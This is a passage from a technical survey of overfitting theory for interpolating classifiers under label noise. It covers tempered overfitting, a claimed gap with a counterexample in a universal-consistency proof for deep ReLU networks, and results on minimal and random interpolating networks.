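No theory yet explains the slope. For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues use approximations from statistical physics to derive a different value. If the kernel's feature variances decay like k^(−a), with a > 1, the interpolator's excess squared error tends to (a − 1) times the noise variance. In d dimensions, this excess error is 1/d times the noise variance for the Laplace kernel and the tangent kernel of a ReLU network. Infinitely wide networks should therefore be much less sensitive to noise in high dimensions, but the trained classifiers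 showed no such reduction.

A slope of one is also hard to reconcile with the newer experiments. At a flip rate of 0.1, it would mean that the error rises by several percentage points between the best stopping time and interpolation, unless it was already high at the best stopping time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found almost no increase in their largest networks. Their task is harder and their samples are small, so the error at the best stopping time may have been high. They also used different architectures and, with the logistic loss, altered the images in every pass. None of the experiments isolates the factor responsible.

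Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) report in *Benign Overfitting in Classification* that a residual network overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which is much larger and more varied. They attribute the difference to the number of parameters relative to the number of examples. In their theoretical model, benign overfitting can fail under label noise when the parameters do not greatly outnumber the examples. This agrees with the finding that late deterioration disappears in larger networks. Their CIFAR-10 result need not conflict with the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues found on the same dataset. If one per cent of a dataset's labels are wrong, a slope of one adds only one percentage point to the test error, which is easy to overlook.

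### What a finite experiment can establish

Consistency depends on the limit of the error as the sample size grows, and a curve that ends at a finite sample size is compatible with many limits. Suppose one rule has a clean error of 1/(3 ln n), the rough estimate given earlier for the Hilbert kernel at a flip rate of 0.2, and another has a clean error of 0.027 + 0.861/√n, which levels off at 2.7 per cent.

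| Training examples | Rule with limit zero | Rule with limit 0.027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 15,800 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.1% | 3.1% |

With 10,000 test images, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than any difference between the two rules in this table. Although only one of the rules is consistent, an experimenter could not distinguish them from these measurements.

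The limit also depends on how the training procedure changes with n. A network of fixed size cannot interpolate noisy data once n is large enough, so the width or depth must grow, and different ways of growing it may lead to different limits. Universal consistency also requires convergence for every distribution, and an experiment covers only a few.

Evidence against consistency is easier to find. It consists of an error that stops falling over a wide range of sample sizes, at a level that rises with the flip rate, while the network still fits every label. Early-stopped networks trained on the same data should keep improving as the sample grows, which rules out the possibility that the task is too hard for the architecture. The house-number experiment shows this pattern. Synthetic problems with a known Bayes classifier give stronger evidence because the experimenter can measure the excess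 error directly and generate as much data as the network can be trained on.

Such evidence is not proof, but universal consistency fails if the error provably stays above the optimum on even one distribution. Kornowski and colleagues' theorem on one-dimensional inputs gives such a distribution for two-layer ReLU networks in the limit of training.

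## A universal consistency theorem for deep ReLU networks and the gap in its proof

The positive theorems on neural networks so far assume a high dimension, a special activation or special initial weights. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) claims a much stronger result, that ReLU networks that minimise the logistic loss over growing classes interpolate the training data and are consistent for every distribution. But the proof has a gap, and one step is false for a very simple noisy problem. Other work shows that large classes contain both very good and very bad interpolators, and that choosing the smallest or a random interpolator leads to tempered overfitting.

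In this section, d is the input dimension, p is the flip rate, θ is the list of a network's weights, and R(θ) is the network's zero-one risk.

### The theorem

The inputs lie in the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ. For each sample size n, fix an architecture whose width or number of layers is at least n. The class consists of the networks with this architecture that have at most cn nonzero weights, none larger than π(n). Let θ̂ₙ be the network in the class with the smallest average logistic loss on the training set. Ko and Huo state that, for a suitable constant c and increasing function π, R(θ̂ₙ) tends to the Bayes risk with probability one for every distribution.

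They present this as the answer to the question Radhakrishnan and colleagues left open about interpolating networks of finite width and depth. They also remark that the only property of the logistic loss the proof uses is that its minimiser makes no training errors, so the same conclusion holds for any other continuous loss with that property.

The minimiser interpolates if the class contains a network with a loss of at most (ln 2)/n on every example, because the minimiser's average loss is then also at most (ln 2)/n. A single misclassified example would contribute at least (ln 2)/n to the average, and the other examples would add a positive amount, so the minimiser misclassifies none.

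Such a network does not exist for every distribution. It cannot exist when inputs with positive probability have noisy labels, and neither can any other interpolating rule. The weight limit also restricts how steeply a score can change, so two examples with opposite labels cannot both have a small loss if their inputs are extremely close. For any π fixed in advance, some distributions without atoms have inputs that cluster so tightly that such pairs occur at infinitely many sample sizes. The theorem therefore needs a restriction on the distribution, such as a bounded density, under which the closest two inputs are rarely much less than n^(−2/d) apart.

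Ko and Huo also call the classifiers computationally feasible because they minimise a convex loss. But the logistic loss is convex in the score, not in the weights of a deep network, so finding the minimiser is not a convex problem. The theorem does not cover the networks that gradient descent produces.

### The steps of the proof

The proof follows a method Abraham Wald developed for maximum-likelihood estimates. For a fixed ε > 0, a bad network is one whose risk is at least R∗ + ε.

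1. *One space.* Put the networks of all sizes into a single space and add limit points until the space is *compact*, which means that any cover by open sets contains a finite cover. Ko and Huo use a standard construction for this, the Stone–Čech compactification.
2. *Reference point.* Choose a point θ₀ in this space whose score is a continuous function with a risk within ε/2 of R∗.
3. *Neighbourhoods.* For a set U of networks and an example (x, y), let the smallest error be 0 if at least one network in U classifies the example correctly, and 1 otherwise. Around each bad network, choose a neighbourhood U so small that the expected smallest error on a fresh example is still above R(θ₀).
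4. *Finite cover.* By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods contain all the bad networks.
5. *Law of large numbers.* In each of these neighbourhoods, the average smallest error on the training set converges to its expected value. No network in the neighbourhood has a lower training error than this average. For large n, every bad network therefore has a training error above R(θ₀).
6. *Conclusion.* The network θ̂ₙ has a training error of zero, so it is not bad.

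### A bad network that fits every label

The counterexample below and the diagnosis after it are not taken from the published literature, which appears to contain no correction or reply.

Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and let η be 0.8 everywhere. The Bayes classifier always predicts +1, and the Bayes risk is 0.2. Choose a width w smaller than the distance between any two training inputs, and let

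f(x) = −1 + Σ 2 max(0, 1 − |x − Xᵢ|/w),

where the sum runs over the examples with positive labels. The score is +1 at every positive example and −1 at every negative one, so f fits all the labels. Away from the narrow spikes it is negative, which is the wrong prediction.

With 1,000 examples, a width of 10⁻⁷ is small enough in about 90 per cent of samples. The score is then positive on about 0.00008 of the interval, and the zero-one risk is 0.79995. If we multiply the scores by 8, the loss on each example falls below (ln 2)/1000, so the network also meets the proof's criterion for interpolation.

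Each spike needs three ReLU units, so one hidden layer with 3n units is enough, and the theorem allows this architecture. Its proof requires c and π only to be large enough for interpolation, so we can also make them large enough for f. With w = n⁻⁴, such a network exists for every sufficiently large n, with probability one.

Step 5 is therefore false. A bad network with zero training error exists at every large sample size, even though R(θ₀) is at least 0.2. The remark about other losses is also false. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is continuous, and its smallest average in this class is zero, so all its minimisers interpolate. But f is one of these minimisers, because its average hinge loss is also zero.

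The spikes aren't needed to show that the argument fails. Applying steps 3 to 5 to all networks instead of only the bad ones, with 0.1 in place of R(θ₀), would show that every network eventually has a training error above 0.1, because no network has a risk below 0.2. This contradicts the first part of the proof, in which the minimiser has a training error of zero. A valid version of step 5 would amount to one-sided uniform convergence, which is impossible for a class that interpolates noisy labels.

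### Where the argument breaks

The error is in step 3. As a neighbourhood shrinks to a network θ, the smallest error of any network in it on a fixed example rises to the error of θ, at least where the score of θ is not zero. Ko and Huo infer that the expectation of this smallest error rises to R(θ). For a sequence of shrinking neighbourhoods, this follows from the monotone convergence theorem. But no sequence of neighbourhoods shrinks to a point that the compactification adds, and for more general families of neighbourhoods the inference can fail.

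For example, for each finite set F of points in [0, 1], let g_F be 1 on F and 0 elsewhere. At any given x, g_F(x) becomes 1 once F grows to include x, but the average of g_F over the interval is 0 for every F.

Networks can behave in the same way. For each finite set F, take a network h_F with score −1 at the points of F and +1 outside narrow spikes around them, and let the total length of the spikes shrink as F grows. The score at any given input is −1 once F contains that input. By compactness, these networks accumulate at some added point θ∗, whose score, computed separately at each input, is −1 everywhere. In the example with η = 0.8, θ∗ therefore has a risk of 0.8 and counts as bad. But every neighbourhood of θ∗ contains networks h_F with spikes so short that their risk is as close to 0.2 as we like. The expected smallest error in every neighbourhood of θ∗ is therefore at most 0.2, so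 no neighbourhood satisfies step 3.

Defining scores at the added points is a separate problem. Ko and Huo take the map that sends each network to its score function and extend it to the whole compactified space, with values in the unit ball of continuous functions. The Stone–Čech construction guarantees such an extension only when the target is compact, and this ball is not. It contains an infinite sequence of spikes of height 1 on disjoint intervals, and the maximum difference between any two of them is 1, so no subsequence converges.

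No continuous extension of the kind the proof uses can exist. The proof requires every function in the ball to be the score of some point in the space. Since a continuous map sends a compact space to a compact set, the ball would have to be compact, but it is not. One can still extend the score separately at each input, as in the example of θ∗, but the result need not be a continuous, or even measurable, function of the input.

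Two smaller claims also fail:

- Step 4 requires the bad networks to form a closed set. Suppose we reverse all the scores in the last example. The resulting networks are all bad, but they accumulate at a point that predicts +1 everywhere, which is optimal.
- A score of exactly zero counts as a positive prediction. A network with score zero at a negative example therefore makes an error there, but networks arbitrarily close to it have slightly negative scores and do not.

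### What this leaves open

The counterexample disproves the remark and invalidates the proof, but it does not refute the theorem for the logistic minimiser. The network f is probably not that minimiser, because narrow spikes need steep slopes, and weights of the same size could produce larger scores at the training points if the spikes were wider.

The results on one-dimensional inputs suggest that the minimiser may still be inconsistent. With one hidden layer, limits on the number and size of the weights also limit the total change in slope. The margin problem of Kornowski and colleagues penalises a similar quantity, and overfitting at its local minima is tempered. If the logistic minimiser behaves the same way, the theorem is false for this distribution. This is only an analogy, because the constraints differ and the number of units is only proportional to n.

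### A second theorem, which the published version omits

In a preprint from January 2024, Ko and Huo also gave a convergence rate for logistic minimisers. If η belongs to a suitable class of functions, they claimed, these networks interpolate and their excess zero-one risk falls at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The proof combines two claims:

- The training inputs are usually at least a constant times n^(−2/d) apart. A smooth function can therefore have the right sign at all of them, and some network in the class approximates this function closely enough to interpolate.
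- The VC dimension of the class is at most of order n^(1−m), where n^(−m) is the best possible rate. A standard bound then controls the gap between training error and true error.

These claims cannot both be true when labels are noisy. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension V can label n points in at most (en/V)^V ways. If η is 0.8 everywhere, any particular labeling has probability at most 0.8ⁿ. The chance that the class can fit the observed labels is therefore at most

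(en/V)^V · 0.8ⁿ.

In one of Ko and Huo's examples, the smoothness of η equals the dimension, the best rate is n^(−1/3), and V is of order n^(2/3). With a million examples and V = 10,000, the first factor is about e^56,000 and the second is about e^(−223,000), so interpolation is practically impossible.

The second claim is probably the one that fails. The class also allows units with a periodic activation and puts no limit on the size of the weights. A single unit of unlimited frequency, like sin(wx), can label arbitrarily many well-chosen points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite. The bound that Ko and Huo cite is for activations with finitely many linear pieces.

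The version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning omits this theorem but keeps the universal consistency theorem, with the same proof. It also keeps a rate theorem for networks that minimise the number of training errors instead of the logistic loss. The abstract attributes "a benign overfitting behavior" to these networks, but their classes have a VC dimension below order n, so the networks cannot interpolate noisy labels. Uniform convergence keeps their training error close to the Bayes risk.

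### Good and bad minimisers in the same class

Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, had already shown that minimising the training loss over a large class does not determine how well the result predicts. For the squared loss, they construct a good and a bad interpolator in the same class of functions, as follows:

1. Divide the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ into cells of side s and predict the mean training label in each cell. This *histogram rule* is consistent if s tends to zero slowly enough that nsᵈ still tends to infinity.
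2. Shift the grid so that no training input lies too close to the edge of a cell. One of (n + 1)ᵈ candidate shifts always works, and a fast search can find it one coordinate at a time.
3. Place a tiny cube around each training input and add a constant there, so that the prediction becomes the recorded label. If an input occurs several times, use the mean of its labels.

This gives the good interpolator. The bad interpolator reverses the sign of the histogram outside the tiny cubes and adjusts the constants inside them to fit the same labels. Both are versions of the overwriting construction described at the beginning, but they overwrite small regions instead of single points.

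If the tiny cubes shrink to single points, the good rule's squared error converges to its minimum for every distribution. This includes distributions with atoms, because the rule fits the mean label at a repeated input, which minimizes the squared loss there. The bad rule converges to the correct function at the atoms and to its negative everywhere else. For example, if the labels are ±1, η is 0.8 everywhere and the inputs have no atoms, the good rule's scores approach 0.6 and the bad rule's approach −0.6. Their zero-one risks then approach 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, and the bad rule's excess squared error approaches 1.44.

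With more data, the bad rule can worsen as quickly as the good rule improves. Suppose the mean label is a Hölder function of x with exponent α, and let s = n^(−1/(2α+d)). Under a condition that keeps the tiny cubes' probability small, each rule's root-mean-square distance from its limit is at most of order √(ln n) · n^(−α/(2α+d)). This rate is optimal for the good rule, up to the logarithmic factor.

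A ReLU network with two hidden layers can approximate both rules. For a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, the expression

max(0, 1 − (1/ε) Σⱼ [ max(0, lⱼ + ε − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − uⱼ + ε) ])

equals 1 at points more than ε inside the box and 0 outside it. This takes 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. With at most n cells and n tiny cubes, the two layers need 4dn and 2n units, or 40,000 and 2,000 units for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions.

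The network theorems in the July 2021 version assume a condition that no distribution satisfies. They require the largest probability of any cube with half-side ρ to be negligible compared with ρᵈ, but some cube always has a probability of about ρᵈ or more. The conclusion still follows directly for inputs with a bounded density, because the network differs from the histogram rule only near cell boundaries and training inputs, and the total probability of these regions tends to zero if ε and the tiny cubes shrink fast enough.

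Mücke and Steinwart describe their training algorithm as "useless for practical purposes", but their construction shows why proving that gradient descent reaches a global minimum of the training loss is not enough to guarantee good predictions. The proof must also identify which minimum, because the same architecture contains interpolators that converge at any slower polynomial rate and others that are inconsistent to varying degrees.

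These theorems and the analysis in the 2025 journal version are for the squared loss, so they do not cover the logistic loss.

### The smallest network that fits the data

The bad interpolators are artificial, which raises the question of what happens under a sensible selection rule. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies two such rules. One selects the network with the fewest weights among those of a given depth that fit the data. The other draws a network at random from all those of a given size that fit the data.

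The inputs are strings of d bits. The units output 0 or 1, every connection has weight 0 or 1, and each unit has an integer threshold and a scaling factor of −1, 0 or 1. A small "teacher" network determines the clean labels, and noise flips each label independently with probability p. The networks have at least 16 layers. The sample size must grow faster than d² log d, but slowly enough that the same input rarely occurs twice. For uniformly distributed 50-bit inputs, with all constants set to one, this allows roughly 14,000 to 34 million examples.

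Under both rules, the expected zero-one risk approaches 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 for p = 0.2. Overfitting is therefore tempered, and the limit is the same as for the one-nearest-neighbour rule when the clean label is locally constant.

For the smallest network, the proof compares two estimates of how much information the network contains about the training set. In a simplified version of the argument, let q be the probability that the network's prediction at a fresh input differs from the clean label.

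1. *Upper bound.* A list of which labels the noise flipped takes about nH(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Harel and colleagues show how to combine the teacher with a memory for the flips in a network of about nH(p) weights. Each weight is one bit, so the smallest interpolating network contains at most about nH(p) bits.
2. *Lower bound.* At a training example, the network disagrees with the clean label exactly when the recorded label is flipped. At a fresh example, disagreement and flip are independent events with probabilities q and p. For the network to treat the training examples differently in this way, it must contain at least

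 p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q))

 bits per training example.
3. *Comparison.* The lower bound equals H(p) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), measured in bits. The upper bound leaves almost no room for the divergence, so q must approach p. The zero-one risk, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, then approaches 2p(1 − p).

The second step applies to any interpolating rule under independent label flips. With p = 0.2 it gives the following minimum amounts of information:

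| Disagreement with the clean label, q | Bits per training example |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 1.99 |

A consistent interpolator must therefore contain more bits per example as the sample grows. It has to confine each wrong label to a tiny region and store that region's location, which takes more bits as the region shrinks. The smallest network has no spare capacity for this. Nikolaou's measure of storage, by contrast, is the same for every interpolator because it counts only information about the labels given the inputs.

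If the flips can depend on the input, Harel and colleagues prove only an upper bound of 1 − 2^(−H(p)) on the risk. The bound is 0.28 for p = 0.1 and 0.39 for p = 0.2.

### A random network that fits the data

The second rule draws every weight, threshold and scaling factor uniformly at random and keeps the network only if it fits all the labels. This network can have far more weights than there are examples. With n = 1,000,000 examples, a width of n^(3/4) gives about 32,000 units per layer and about a billion weights between two consecutive layers.

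The proof replaces the network's size with the negative logarithm of the probability that a random network fits the data. A scaling factor of 0 switches a unit off, whatever its incoming weights are. A large network can therefore reproduce a small one if its spare units are off, and the resulting reduction in probability depends on the number of units rather than the number of weights. The risk differs from 2p(1 − p) by at most the order of √(N log D / n), where N is the number of units and D is the sum of the largest width and the input dimension.

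Neither rule uses gradient descent, so avoiding catastrophic overfitting does not require an implicit bias towards large margins. The disagreement with the clean label also approaches p, which matches the slope of about one that Mallinar and colleagues measured in trained networks. This match is suggestive, but it does not explain their measurements, because gradient descent does not select the smallest network that fits or sample uniformly from those that fit. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that 16 layers and widths above n^(3/4) may be impractical.

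These theorems do not directly contradict a claim of universal consistency, because that claim concerns a fixed distribution, while the distribution in the theorems changes with n. It changes because the number of bits must increase with n. With a fixed number of bits there are only finitely many inputs, so under label noise the same input eventually occurs with both labels, and no classifier can interpolate the data.

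According to Harel and colleagues, Manoj and Srebro had proved a similar result in 2023 for the shortest computer program that reproduces the training labels. That program's overfitting is also tempered, although programs can represent a far wider range of rules than small networks can.

### Logistic loss with restricted networks

Proofs of consistency for deep networks usually restrict the class so that it cannot interpolate noisy labels. Ko and Huo's theorem was meant to extend a 1993 result by András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi. The 1993 result concerns networks with one hidden layer of sigmoidal units, where the width grows more slowly than n/ln n. Uniform convergence then holds, and the resulting classifiers are strongly consistent for every distribution, although Ko and Huo describe them as computationally infeasible.

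Zhang, Shi and Zhou proved convergence rates under the logistic loss for ReLU networks with limits on depth, width, the number of nonzero weights and the size of the output. The ideal score is unbounded, so no bounded network can approximate it everywhere, and they derived an inequality that avoids this problem. If η is Hölder smooth, the rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors. If η is a composition of functions that each either depend on only a few variables or take a maximum, the rates do not depend on the input dimension.

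These limits keep the complexity of the class well below n, so the training loss stays close to the true logistic risk and cannot fall far below L∗. The networks are therefore logistically consistent and calibrated, but they leave many noisy labels unfitted. Ko and Huo's classes allow enough nonzero weights to interpolate, but because that number is proportional to n, this method of proof does not work for them.
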